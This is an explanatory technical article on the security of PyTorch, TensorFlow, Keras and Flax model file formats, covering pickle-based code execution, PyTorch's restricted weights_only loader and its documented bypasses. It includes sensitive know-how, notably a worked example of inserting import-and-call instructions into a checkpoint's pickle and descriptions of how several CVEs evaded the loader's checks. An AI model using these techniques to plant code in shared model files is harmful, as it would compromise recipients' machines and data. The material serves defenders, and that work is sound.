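# Security of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax model file formats

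## What a model file contains and how loading one can run code

PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax are software frameworks for building, training and running machine-learning models. The PyTorch Foundation develops PyTorch, and Google develops TensorFlow. Flax is a neural-network library built on JAX, Google's package for numerical computing. Many TensorFlow users work through Keras, a higher-level interface with its own file formats. People who train a model save it as files and share them, and recipients load them, usually with a function from the same framework. Loading some files only copies numbers into memory, but loading others also runs instructions that the file's maker chose on the recipient's computer.

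### Weights, architecture and serialization

A trained model consists of weights and an architecture. The weights are the arrays of numbers that training adjusted. The architecture specifies the calculations that use those arrays and the order in which they run. To store either one, a program converts objects in memory into a sequence of bytes (serialization). A loader such as PyTorch's `torch.load` later rebuilds the objects from those bytes (deserialization).

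Suppose a model's only weights are a 2×2 matrix named "w", with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Each entry is a four-byte, 32-bit float, so the matrix takes 16 bytes. In the byte order most computers use, they are `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40`. These bytes alone are not enough to recover w, since they could also hold a column of four numbers or eight 16-bit numbers. A usable file also needs the matrix's name, number type and shape. The formats differ largely in how they store this extra information. Some put it in a plain table, while PyTorch's traditional format holds a short program that rebuilds the matrix when it runs.

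The bytes also do not specify how the model uses w. Given the input (1, 1), a model that multiplies w by the input as a column returns (3, 7), while a model that multiplies the input as a row by w returns (4, 6). A weight file does not record which calculation to use, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else. In PyTorch, a weight file usually holds a state dict, a dictionary from parameter names to arrays, which here would have the single entry "w". A full-model file also includes the model's structure or computation. The word "checkpoint" can refer to either kind of file. It means a saved copy of a model's weights, often with the state needed to resume training, and does not identify a format.

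*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveys five frameworks and draws the same line between weight files and full-model files. It also separates formats that serialize code objects directly from those that describe the model declaratively, for example as JSON text. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is of the first kind, and a pickle file is a sequence of instructions that can import and call Python functions. Declarative formats can also be unsafe. The same researchers found that the Keras loader turned entries in a JSON file into calls to Python functions.

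The distinction between weight files and full-model files is also less clear in practice. A pickle refers to classes by name and does not contain their source code, so a PyTorch user who loads a complete model with a custom class still needs that class on their own machine. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a weight file only shifts the need for trust to the code that must accompany it.

### The attacker and the routes to a victim

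The attacker considered here makes or alters a model file and gets someone else to load it. Digregorio and colleagues assume that this attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its software, its configuration or the flags that the victim passes to the loader. So if a file is dangerous only when a protection is off, the attacker needs a user who has already switched it off or a framework version in which it is off by default. Default settings and installed versions therefore matter about as much as the format does.

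The attacker's main goal is arbitrary code execution, which means running code of their choice on the victim's machine. This code normally has the same permissions as the user's own process. On a researcher's workstation, those can include access to cloud credentials and unpublished data, and write access to other models. These attacks target the host machine, and the model itself may still work normally. Attacks on the model's behaviour, such as weights that misclassify one particular image, are a separate subject.

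An attacker can reach victims by uploading the file to a public hub, disguised as a legitimate model. The Hugging Face Hub, a site where anyone can publish models in Git repositories, held more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues wrote. They cite earlier monitoring of the site that found 91 malicious models in three months. They also cite the security company Protect AI, whose scanner had by April 2025 raised 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The smaller count is better evidence that attackers use this route, because the issues in the larger count are scanner flags and may not be attacks.

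The attacker's other route is to send the file directly, by email or through shared cloud storage. Hub scanners don't check files sent this way, so the machine's only protection is the loader and any precautions the recipient takes.

### How a file does harm

In the simplest case, an attacker needs no bug because the format allows code by design. Pickle is the standard example. A normal pickle of w contains instructions to call a function that rebuilds the matrix, and a malicious one also contains instructions to call something else. Those instructions run when the file is loaded, before the user gives the model any input. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by adding a call to Python's `exec` to a pickled sentence. When the recipient loads the file, the inserted code prints a message, and the original sentence is then returned intact. A malicious pickle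 of w could likewise return the right four values, so checking only those values would not reveal the attack.

SavedModel, TensorFlow's own full-model format, also permits code by design, in the form of a computation graph, which is a program made of TensorFlow operations. TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted graphs. Most of a graph's operations run when the user calls the model on an input.

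Other loaders are meant to refuse code, so an attacker has to bypass their protections. For example, Digregorio and colleagues wrote a Keras configuration file that listed `subprocess.run`, the Python function that starts other programs, as a layer of the network. Keras imported the function and called it while loading the model, even with the protective "safe mode" on. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-1550 (a CVE is a public record of one software vulnerability), and Keras 3.9 mitigated it by restricting which modules a file can use. It was one of six previously unknown flaws that the team reported in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. All six allowed code to run at load time. The result for the victim is the same as with a malicious pickle, but developers can patch flaws like these, while they cannot stop pickles from running code without breaking the files that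 rely on that feature.

A parser bug can corrupt memory even when the format has no way to represent code. Framework developers often write the routines that read large arrays in C or C++, which don't automatically check that a write stays inside the memory reserved for it. For example, a file might give w a shape of 2×2 and a data length of 64 bytes. A parser that doesn't check these against each other could reserve 16 bytes based on the shape, copy 64 based on the length, and overwrite the next 48 bytes of memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who knows enough about the memory layout can sometimes use the overwrite to execute code. The overwrite also happens at load time, while the loader is reading the file.

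A stored computation that reads or writes files can cause harm when the model runs. Some TensorFlow operations have effects outside the model. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that an attacker can abuse TensorFlow's interfaces for file and network access during inference, when the model processes an input. For example, a graph could multiply the input by w, return the correct answer, and also write to a file. Loading this model in an isolated test environment would not trigger the write, so someone could see nothing odd and move the model to a production server, where the write would happen during inference.

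Finally, a file can exhaust memory. If the header's shape for w were changed from 2×2 to 1,000,000×1,000,000, the matrix would need four terabytes. A loader that reserves this space before comparing the shape with the 16 bytes in the file will stall or crash the machine. A small compressed archive that expands to an enormous size has the same effect. Both happen at load time, but a stored computation can also build a huge array at run time. These attacks cause an outage but don't let the attacker run code. An outage is more serious on a service that loads models for many customers than on a laptop.

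### "Not affected": Hugging Face's advice on TensorFlow and Flax

The same Hugging Face documentation page says that TensorFlow and Flax checkpoints "are not affected" by pickle, the best-known of these dangers, and recommends loading them into PyTorch models to avoid it. To do this, a user calls the `from_pretrained` function in Transformers, the company's Python library of model definitions, with the argument `from_tf=True` or `from_flax=True`. Transformers uses its own PyTorch code for the architecture and copies in the arrays from the TensorFlow or Flax file, so the weights never pass through a pickle. The *Transformers documentation* for the 4.x versions presents this feature as a convenience that lets people train in one framework and load the result in another.

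In this advice, "checkpoint" has the narrow meaning used in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the same library: the weights that the companion function `save_pretrained` writes to disk. By convention, the 4.x library called these files `tf_model.h5` for TensorFlow and `flax_model.msgpack` for Flax. Both hold weights for an architecture that Transformers already has. The advice is correct for these files, because loading them by that route does not expose the user to pickle's instructions. It does not extend to a SavedModel, which is a program, or to a complete Keras model that contains custom Python code. A file "not affected" by pickle can still be unsafe, because a malformed array file can trigger a parser bug or exhaust memory.

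The advice is also dated. Hugging Face wrote it when safetensors, the company's own weight format, was still an experiment, and its Transformers library has since moved away from TensorFlow and Flax. The release notes for version 4.56.0 (*pypi transformers 4.56.0*) already describe TensorFlow and JAX as deprecated. Other 4.x notes (*New model additions*) say that the TensorFlow and Flax examples were removed, along with a script that converted PyTorch checkpoints to TensorFlow 2. *Transformers v5* (2025) then announced that Hugging Face was "sunsetting" its Flax and TensorFlow support and making PyTorch the sole backend, while working with partners to keep its models compatible with the JAX ecosystem. The full 5.0.0 release followed on 26 January 2026, according to overctrl's *release notes* (2026).

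The release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* do not make clear whether `from_tf` and `from_flax` were removed. They list the deletion of TensorFlow utilities and of references to TensorFlow models in the documentation, but mention neither argument. The signature of `from_pretrained` on Hugging Face's reference page does not settle the question either. It ends in `**kwargs`, Python's notation for any further named arguments, so an option can exist without appearing there.

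The advice seems to apply to the 4.x versions, and relying on it in version 5 without testing it would be unsafe. An error message would be harmless, but if a version accepted the argument and ignored it, the call would load whatever PyTorch weights the repository offered, possibly the pickle the user was trying to avoid.

### Comparing file types and loaders

The advice was too coarse even when it was current, because it compared whole frameworks. PyTorch can load the same file under two settings with very different consequences. Keras uses the extension `.h5` both for weight files and for an older full-model format that can contain pickled Python code. The table follows the classification by Digregorio and colleagues but omits scikit-learn and XGBoost.

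| Framework | File and loader setting | Contents | Can it run arbitrary code by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Pickle-based file, `weights_only=False` | Weights and model | Yes |
| PyTorch | Pickle-based file, `weights_only=True` | Weights | No: the loader accepts only listed types |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Weights and computation graph | Yes |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoint | Weights | No |
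| Keras | `.keras` file, `safe_mode=True` | Weights and model | No: the loader blocks embedded Python code |
| Keras | `.keras` file, `safe_mode=False` | Weights and model | Yes |
| Keras | Older full-model `.h5` file | Weights and model | Yes |
| Keras | Weights-only `.h5` file | Weights | No |

A "no" in the last column describes how the design is meant to work, but the `subprocess.run` attack succeeded in a row marked "no". Protection also depends on the loader's version. Before Keras 3.11.3, opening an older full-model `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True` gave no protection and no warning, because Keras didn't pass the setting to the code that read those files. Since that version, safe mode has restricted them too. The survey's five frameworks did not include Flax, so Flax files need to be examined separately by the same criteria.

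## PyTorch checkpoints and the pickle format

A PyTorch checkpoint is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle inside it. `torch.save` has produced this archive by default since version 1.6.0, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a reference note on saving and loading, describes its contents. These lines save the example matrix:

```python
w = torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]])
torch.save({"w": w}, "w.pt")
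```

| Entry in the archive | Contents for w |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | A pickle of the dictionary, with the name "w", the matrix's shape and a pointer to its numbers |
| `byteorder` | The word "little" or "big" (added in PyTorch 2.1.0) |
| `data/0` | The 16 bytes of w |
| `version` | A version number for the loader to use |

A tensor, PyTorch's name for an array, is a view of a block of memory called a storage. `torch.save` writes each storage to its own file under `data/`, and the pickle records how each tensor maps onto its storage. PyTorch instead pickles tensors on some devices, such as XLA accelerators, as NumPy arrays, so the archive may have no `data/` folder.

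Two tensors can share a storage, which saves space but can expose more data than the user intended. In one of PyTorch's examples, a user takes the first five values of a 999-value tensor and saves only that slice, but the file contains all 999 values. If w were the corner of a larger private matrix, `data/0` would hold the whole matrix. Calling `.clone()` on the slice before saving copies only its values into a new storage.

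Editing the small entries can also change the loaded weights. Changing `byteorder` from "little" to "big" would make a typical machine read the first element of w as about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ instead of 1, even though `data/0` is unchanged. By default, `torch.save` writes a checksum for each entry, but this only helps against accidental damage, because an attacker who edits the file can recompute it.

### Pickle as a stack machine

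Python reads a pickle one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a list where items go on and come off at the same end. Most instructions push a value or combine the values on top. The `STOP` instruction ends loading and returns the top item.

Here is `data.pkl` for w, without the instructions that only remember values for reuse:

```
PROTO       2
EMPTY_DICT                                      # the dictionary to return
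BINUNICODE  'w'                                 # its key
GLOBAL      'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'   # import a function
MARK                                            # start of its arguments
  MARK
    BINUNICODE  'storage'
    GLOBAL      'torch FloatStorage'
    BINUNICODE  '0'                             # the file data/0
    BINUNICODE  'cpu'
    BININT1     4                               # four numbers
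    TUPLE
  BINPERSID                                     # fetch that storage
  BININT1     0                                 # start at its first number
  BININT1     2
  BININT1     2
  TUPLE2                                        # shape (2, 2)
  BININT1     2
  BININT1     1
  TUPLE2                                        # steps between rows, columns
  NEWFALSE                                      # no gradient tracking
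  GLOBAL      'collections OrderedDict'
  EMPTY_TUPLE
  REDUCE                                        # make an empty OrderedDict
  TUPLE                                         # end of the arguments
REDUCE                                          # call _rebuild_tensor_v2
SETITEM                                         # store the result under 'w'
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` imports a module and pushes one of its functions or classes onto the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and a tuple of arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result. Even a harmless checkpoint uses both operations, so a loader can't be made safe by refusing every call. PyTorch's restricted loader, which `torch.load` has used by default since version 2.6, has to permit some calls, and *_weights_only_unpickler.py* lists the `torch._utils._rebuild` functions among those it accepts.

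`STACK_GLOBAL`, part of pickle's protocol 4, does the same thing as `GLOBAL` but takes the module and function names from the stack, where earlier instructions put them. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* sets protocol 2 as the default for saving, so the listing above contains `GLOBAL`. An attacker can use either because Python's unpickler accepts both.

`BUILD` restores an object's attributes. Hugging Face pickles an instance of a small class, `Data`, whose one attribute `important_stuff` is the text "42". The bytes of that file decode to these instructions, again without the memory instructions:

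```
SHORT_BINUNICODE  '__main__'
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'Data'
STACK_GLOBAL                            # find the class Data
EMPTY_TUPLE
NEWOBJ                                  # create an instance
EMPTY_DICT
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'important_stuff'
SHORT_BINUNICODE  '42'
SETITEM
BUILD                                   # copy the dictionary into the instance
STOP
```

If the class defines a `__setstate__` method, `BUILD` calls it with the dictionary. Otherwise, it copies the dictionary's entries into the object. `BUILD` can therefore also run code during loading, although that code comes from the recipient's copy of the class.

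### From an import to code execution

Suppose someone inserts five instructions into `data.pkl`, directly after `PROTO`:

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL 'builtins print'` | Imports `builtins` and fetches `print` | `print` |
| `BINUNICODE 'hello'` | Pushes the text | `print`, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text as a tuple of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
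| `REDUCE` | Calls `print('hello')` | `None` |
| `POP` | Discards the result | empty |

The original instructions then run as before. A user who calls `torch.load("w.pt", weights_only=False)` sees "hello" before the call returns a dictionary with the correct `w`. PyTorch's restricted loader would stop at `print`, which is not on its list of allowed functions.

Tampering can work even if it leaves an extra value on the stack. Hugging Face's altered pickle has no `POP`, so `None` stays at the bottom of the stack, and `STOP` returns the sentence above it.

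Pickle stores functions by name only, so an attacker can use only functions that already exist on the victim's machine. Python's standard library includes `exec`, which runs a string as Python source code, and `os.system`, which passes a string to the operating system's command line. An attacker can therefore store a program in the pickle as text and name one of these functions to run it. Hugging Face gives this as the way around the rule that a pickle cannot define functions. Importing a module can also be enough by itself, because Python executes a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module, but the victim's machine must already have a module whose top-level code does something useful to the attacker.

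Checking the returned object comes too late to prevent an attack. A user can confirm that `torch.load` returned a dictionary, that its only key is "w" and that the matrix is 2×2, but the inserted call may already have copied a password or installed a program. PyTorch's own check of parameter names is also too late, because it happens in `load_state_dict`, which users call after `torch.load` to copy the loaded state dict into a model.

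A useful check has to read the instructions without executing them, as Python's `pickletools` module does. A user can extract `data.pkl` with any ZIP program and pass it to `pickletools.dis` to get listings like those above. In this example, the listing would clearly show the import of `print`. Hostile files can be harder to read, and the scanners that automate this work miss some of them.

### State dicts and whole modules

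A PyTorch user can save a model in two ways. This class multiplies its input, as a row, by w:

```python
class Tiny(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.w = torch.nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]]))

    def forward(self, x):
        return x @ self.w

model = Tiny()
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "state.pt")   # the state dict
torch.save(model, "whole.pt")                # the whole module
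```

The pickle in `state.pt` rebuilds a dictionary that holds `w`. The pickle in `whole.pt` also looks up the class `Tiny`, creates an instance and uses `BUILD` to restore its attributes. Neither file contains the `forward` method. If the recipient's version of `Tiny` computes `self.w @ x`, then `whole.pt` loads without an error and the model gives different outputs.

PyTorch recommends saving the state dict rather than the whole module, for compatibility. This also helps security, because a legitimate state dict needs few functions and the restricted loader can read it. A whole module needs its own class and often many others. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, announced that loading whole-module files would fail under the new default and told users to set `weights_only=False` for them. People who publish whole modules therefore push their users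 towards the dangerous setting.

But "state dict" describes the object a benign file returns, and the loader cannot confirm that before reading the file's instructions. The file with the inserted `print` call returns a valid state dict, but loading it with `weights_only=False` also runs the call. The `.pt` extension doesn't help either, since PyTorch users give it to state dicts, whole modules and TorchScript archives. Asking for "only the weights" therefore doesn't protect a recipient who loads them with an unrestricted unpickler.

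PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as published with version 2.6.0, lists untrusted models among the subjects that do not count as vulnerabilities. It describes models as programs and says that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". It advises users to distribute weights separately from Python code, run untrusted models in an isolated environment and never load an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`. It rates safetensors as the safest option for sharing weights.

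### TorchScript archives

A module saved whole still depends on Python source code stored elsewhere. TorchScript is the older of PyTorch's two formats that store the computation itself. `torch.jit.script` compiles a module into TorchScript, a language based on a subset of Python, and `torch.jit.save` writes the module's methods, submodules, parameters and attributes to an archive. A C++ program can load the archive on a machine without Python.

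*PAIT TCHST 301*, a threat description from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, gives the layout: source files under `code/`, two pickles named `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl`, and a `version` file. For the example model, a file under `code/` would contain the multiplication by w, and `data.pkl` would describe the module's attributes, including w.

The two pickles have caused some confusion about the danger. *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024), an article for the security company Snyk, lists TorchScript among the formats that can contain deserialization exploits. This is right for any tool that opens `data.pkl` with Python's own unpickler. But `torch.jit.load` has to work without Python, so it uses a pickle reader written in C++, which cannot import `print` or `exec` as the earlier example does.

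The greater concern is the stored program, which `torch.jit.load` compiles from the source under `code/`. Most of it runs when the user calls the model, but some can run during loading, because a TorchScript class may define its own `__setstate__` method, which the loader executes while it rebuilds the object. A scripted module also keeps its `if` statements, so a malicious one could behave normally in every test and act only on a particular input. Tracing records the operations PyTorch performs on one sample input, so a traced module keeps only the path that the sample took, but the recipient cannot assume that an attacker used tracing.

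PyTorch's patches show that the risk is real. CVE-2025-32434 allowed code execution even with `weights_only=True`, and PyTorch fixed it in a patch titled "Prevent torch.jit.load path in torch.load when weights_only=True". GitLab's advisory page for PyTorch also lists memory-corruption flaws in TorchScript's C++ code before version 2.2.0. It lists an unsafe use of Python's `eval` in TorchScript's type-annotation parser as well, which PyTorch fixed in version 1.13.1.

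PyTorch has deprecated TorchScript, and its *TorchScript* (2018) page, last updated in July 2025, directs users to `torch.export` instead. Python 3.14 then broke TorchScript by changing how it handles annotations. According to PyTorch's *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*, the developers skipped the TorchScript tests on that version and added a warning for users. Deprecation does not affect the archives already in circulation, and new flaws in the loader may now get less attention.

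### torch.export packages

`torch.export`, the replacement, traces a model and produces a graph of tensor operations with nearly all Python control flow removed. For the example model the graph is short, and in simplified form it reads:

```
%p_w    = placeholder
%x      = placeholder
%matmul = call_function[torch.ops.aten.matmul.default](%x, %p_w)
return (%matmul,)
```

`torch.export.save` writes this graph and its weights to a ZIP archive with the extension `.pt2`. In PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025), a JSON file under `models/` holds the graph, and a file such as `data/weights/weight_0` holds the 16 bytes of w. A second JSON file maps the name "w" to those bytes. As described, the format looks declarative, with the structure stored as text and the numbers as raw data.

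The loader is less safe than the package layout suggests. PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025) states that `torch.export.load` uses pickle internally and warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." The optional folder of sample inputs, which `torch.save` produces, can contain a pickle, and so can the weights. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026), a submission to the vulnerability database VulDB, describes two ways for a package to reach the unrestricted unpickler. The package's creator can set `use_pickle` to true in the JSON file that describes the weights, or supply data that makes the first loading attempt fail, after which PyTorch falls back to `weights_only=False`. The safer default in `torch.load` gave no protection, and `torch.export.load` had no argument that let users forbid unrestricted unpickling.

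VulDB accepted the submission, and OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) reproduces the resulting record of 22 March 2026. The severity score is 1.9 out of 10, based on a low impact on the victim's data and system. That score is hard to reconcile with arbitrary code execution, and it is not a good reason to trust `.pt2` files from strangers. The record lists 2.10.0 as the only affected version and gives no fixed one, so it is unclear from the record whether later releases have the same fallback. At the time, PyTorch had not responded to the pull request that reported the problem. The API reference still included the general warning about pickle when PyTorch updated that page in April 2026.

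A `.pt2` package can also contain machine code. AOTInductor, PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler, turns a graph into a shared library (a `.so` file) and, for Nvidia GPUs, compiled GPU programs. The archive has a folder for these files, and the function `load_pt2` loads them. An attacker who supplies the library does not need a pickle to run code, and inspecting only the JSON graph would not reveal what the library does.

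## PyTorch's restricted loader

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` reads the same `data.pkl` through a different unpickler, which PyTorch's developers wrote for this purpose. Python's own unpickler imports whatever module a file names. The restricted one imports nothing: it looks up each name in a table and raises an error if the name is missing. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's code for it handles 34 pickle instructions and refuses all others, including `STACK_GLOBAL`. The instructions that matter most for security compare as follows:

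| Instruction | Python's unpickler | Restricted loader in 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Imports any module and fetches the named item | Fetches the item from the table |
| `REDUCE` | Calls any function | Calls only listed functions and classes |
| `NEWOBJ` | Creates an instance of any class | Creates instances of listed classes only |
| `BUILD` | Sets the state of any object | Sets the state of tensors, parameters, `OrderedDict` and other listed types |
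| `APPEND` | Appends to any object that allows it | Appends to lists only |
| `SETITEM` | Sets an item on any object that allows it | The same, with no check on the type |

The table of names holds PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, twelve functions that rebuild tensors, and a few standard Python items such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and `complex`. Users can add to it.

### Loading w, and a file that names `print`

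The pickle for w has three `GLOBAL` instructions. The first names `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, which is in the table. The second names `torch.FloatStorage`, which the table maps to a small stand-in object that records the number type. At `BINPERSID`, the instruction that fetches data from outside the pickle, the loader checks that the request begins with "storage" and reads the 16 bytes in `data/0`. The third `GLOBAL` names `collections.OrderedDict`, which is also in the table. The loader allows both `REDUCE` instructions because they call items in the table, and `torch.load` returns the same dictionary as the unrestricted loader would.

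In the altered file that prints "hello", the instruction after `PROTO` is `GLOBAL 'builtins print'`. The loader joins the two words into `builtins.print`, finds no such entry and raises an error. It never reads the text "hello", and the user gets no dictionary, even though the rest of the file is sound.

The loader refuses any name from the modules `sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`, even if the user has added that name to the table. This blocks `os.system`, which Python records as `posix.system` on Linux and `nt.system` on Windows. The loader blocks `exec` and `subprocess.run` only because they aren't in the table, so a user who added them would make them available to a hostile file.

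The error message is a weak point. It includes a suggestion that re-running with `weights_only=False` "will likely succeed", with a warning that this can result in arbitrary code execution and is only for files from a trusted source. In 2.6.0, PyTorch included this suggestion even when the refused name came from one of the four blocked modules, which a legitimate weight file has almost no reason to name.

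### From an option to the default

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the `weights_only` option to PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022. The commit that introduced it, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, left it off by default. The first list of permitted types was shorter than the current one: basic Python values and containers, tensors, parameters, storages and sizes.

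PyTorch 2.4 began warning users that the default would change, and version 2.6 made `weights_only=True` the default. The announcement by mikaylagawarecki cited a recent case where a ByteDance intern attacked the company's training cluster, partly by planting exploits in model checkpoints. The attacker was an insider, and colleagues had reason to trust the checkpoints.

The new default applies only if the program doesn't pass its own `pickle_module`, an argument that substitutes another unpickler. Two environment variables can also change the setting, which helps people who can't edit the code that calls `torch.load`:

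- `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns the restricted loader on for every call, including calls that pass `weights_only=False`.
- `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns it off, but only for calls that don't pass `weights_only` at all.

State dicts of plain tensors loaded as before. Whole modules and files in PyTorch's old `.tar` format stopped loading. Files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types needed extra permissions.

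Kellas and colleagues estimated how much this affects Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, extracted the names in each pickle without running it, and compared them with PyTorch's default table. Of the 1,426 repositories they could process, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the restricted loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The files used only 36 different unlisted names, many from NumPy and Transformers. The share of repositories whose main weights would be refused may be lower, because the refused file may not be the one that holds them.

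Some libraries responded by switching the protection off. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library whose models use unlisted names. Its loading function passes `weights_only=False`, so people who load a flair model in the newest PyTorch get the unrestricted unpickler without setting that argument themselves. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` would restore the protection, but flair models would then fail to load.

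### Widening the allowlist

A user who wants to keep the restricted loader can add the missing names instead:

```python
torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt")
torch.serialization.add_safe_globals([SomeClass])
torch.load("model.pt")
```

The first line shows which names in the file are not on the loader's allowlist, without executing the pickle. It can miss types that are created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types, in which case the loader raises a second error.

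`add_safe_globals` adds functions and classes to an allowlist without testing whether they are safe, so its name is misleading. According to PyTorch, loading can then call the listed functions, create instances of the listed classes and set their state. The file supplies the arguments. Kellas and colleagues illustrate pickling with an invented library whose function `read_weights_to_tensor` takes a filename. If a user allowlisted that function, then even without `exec`, a hostile checkpoint could call it with the path of any file the user can read.

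Classes carry a similar risk. The restricted loader uses one list for functions and classes, so a file can use `REDUCE` to call a listed class and run its constructor. It can also use `BUILD` to pass arbitrary data to the class's `__setstate__` method. Developers usually write these methods for data from their own programs and don't check for hostile values. A user therefore has to read the code behind each name before adding it to the list. Because the name comes from the file, it is poor evidence on its own that the code is safe.

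Names added with `add_safe_globals` stay available to every later `torch.load` call in the same process until the program clears them. The context manager `torch.serialization.safe_globals` limits them to one block of code, which is better for a program that loads files from several sources.

### CVE-2025-32434: TorchScript files went around the check

For more than two years, the restricted loader had a vulnerability that did not involve its table. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the security conference DEF CON (Zhou and Song, 2025), explains that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript archives when `weights_only=True`. GitHub's advisory, as the vulnerability database OSV reproduces it, rates the flaw critical and credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it, but does not explain the cause.

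The behaviour came from an older convenience feature, described in PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load*, which made `torch.load` look for a file named `constants.pkl` at the top level of the archive. If it found one, it passed the whole archive to `torch.jit.load`, which does not use the restricted unpickler. An attacker could therefore bypass the user's `weights_only=True` setting by including that file. Zhou and Song report that they found several vulnerabilities in TorchScript and used them to run code.

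The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists 2.5.1 and earlier as the affected versions and 2.6.0 as the fix. That range includes versions before 1.13, which had no restricted mode to bypass. In 2.6.0, `torch.load` still recognises a TorchScript archive but raises an error if `weights_only` is on. This change does not protect someone who calls `torch.jit.load` directly on an untrusted file.

### CVE-2026-24747: two missing checks

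The second flaw was inside the restricted unpickler. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) again credits Zhou and rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory during loading and possibly execute code, without naming a forbidden function. The advisory lists two causes.

The first is the `SETITEM` row in the table above. For a dictionary, this instruction stores a value under a key, which is how w is stored under the name "w". Item assignment works differently on other objects. On a tensor, for example, it writes numbers into the tensor's memory. The 2.6.0 code checks that the target of `APPEND` is a list, but it applies `SETITEM` and its plural form `SETITEMS` to whatever object is on the stack.

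The other cause is a mismatch between the two sizes that a checkpoint records for each storage. The pickle for w declares four numbers, and the archive holds the matching 16 bytes in `data/0`. If an attacker changed the declared count to 400 and left `data/0` alone, the pickle would describe 1,600 bytes, but the file would supply only 16. Unless the loader compares the two sizes, later code can read or write past the end of the real data.

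PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10.0. The 2.6.0 code also has a mistake that neither advisory mentions. According to an error message, `BINPERSID` identifiers must be tuples or integers, but a double negative in the condition makes the loader reject integers and accept text. This may be harmless, but it shows how easily mistakes can survive in hand-written checks.

An automated dependency checker that relies on the GitHub record alone can miss CVE-2026-24747, because that record names the package `pytorch`, while people install it from Python's package index as `torch`. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) maintains an advisory database for that index, and its entry, PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), uses the right name. A record from July 2026, PyPA's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), describes the same flaw under the name `pytorch`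 and is not a third bypass. Upgrading to 2.10.0 does not fix CVE-2026-4538, the separate flaw in `torch.export.load`.

### What PyTorch now promises

PyTorch's description of the restricted loader has become more cautious. In version 2.6.0, the warning in the `torch.load` documentation applied "unless `weights_only` parameter is set to `True`". That version's security policy called this setting "secure to our knowledge", but noted that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. Zhou's first flaw became public after that release, which already contained the fix.

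In October 2025, a revision titled "Document limitations of weights_only in SECURITY.md and torch.load doc" added the setting's limitations to PyTorch's documentation. PyTorch now describes `weights_only` as narrowing the opportunities for remote code execution. The setting does not guard against denial of service, such as a checkpoint that exhausts memory. The developers try to prevent memory corruption but warn that it may still be possible during loading or afterwards.

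In the "afterwards" case, a file loads correctly but causes trouble in the user's own code. PyTorch's example is a sparse tensor, which stores only some of a matrix's values along with their positions. A sparse version of w might list the value 4 at row 1, column 1, counting from zero. If a hostile file gave the row as 900, code that used it without checking could access memory far outside the matrix.

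PyTorch's version 2.14 documentation for `torch.load` says that the restricted loader now always checks the positions in any sparse tensors it loads, even though this can be slow for large files. The check can't help if the user's program later combines two ordinary tensors from the file into a sparse one. The page's warning, "Never load data from an untrusted source," no longer makes an exception for `weights_only=True`.

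Taken literally, this rules out most downloads from a public hub. PyTorch has, however, patched both bypasses as vulnerabilities, which it does not do for code execution under `weights_only=False`. The restricted loader is therefore worth using on every pickle checkpoint, but a stranger's file still needs an up-to-date version of PyTorch and an isolated machine.

### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

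PyTorch's table is the same for every model, which is why flair's models fail. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to replace it with a list tailored to the library that made the model. Their tool reads the library's source code, starting from the class of the model that the user expects to load, and works out what a legitimate pickle of that class would need:

1. If the class defines a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle how to rebuild an object, PickleBall permits the function that this method returns and then examines the types of its arguments.
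2. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
3. It repeats this for each new class until none are left.

The result is two lists, one of names that a file may import and a shorter one of functions that it may call. This is stricter than PyTorch's single list, where permission to use a class includes permission to call it. For flair, the tool permitted 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models used 34 imports and 6 calls, so the policies are still much wider than they need to be.

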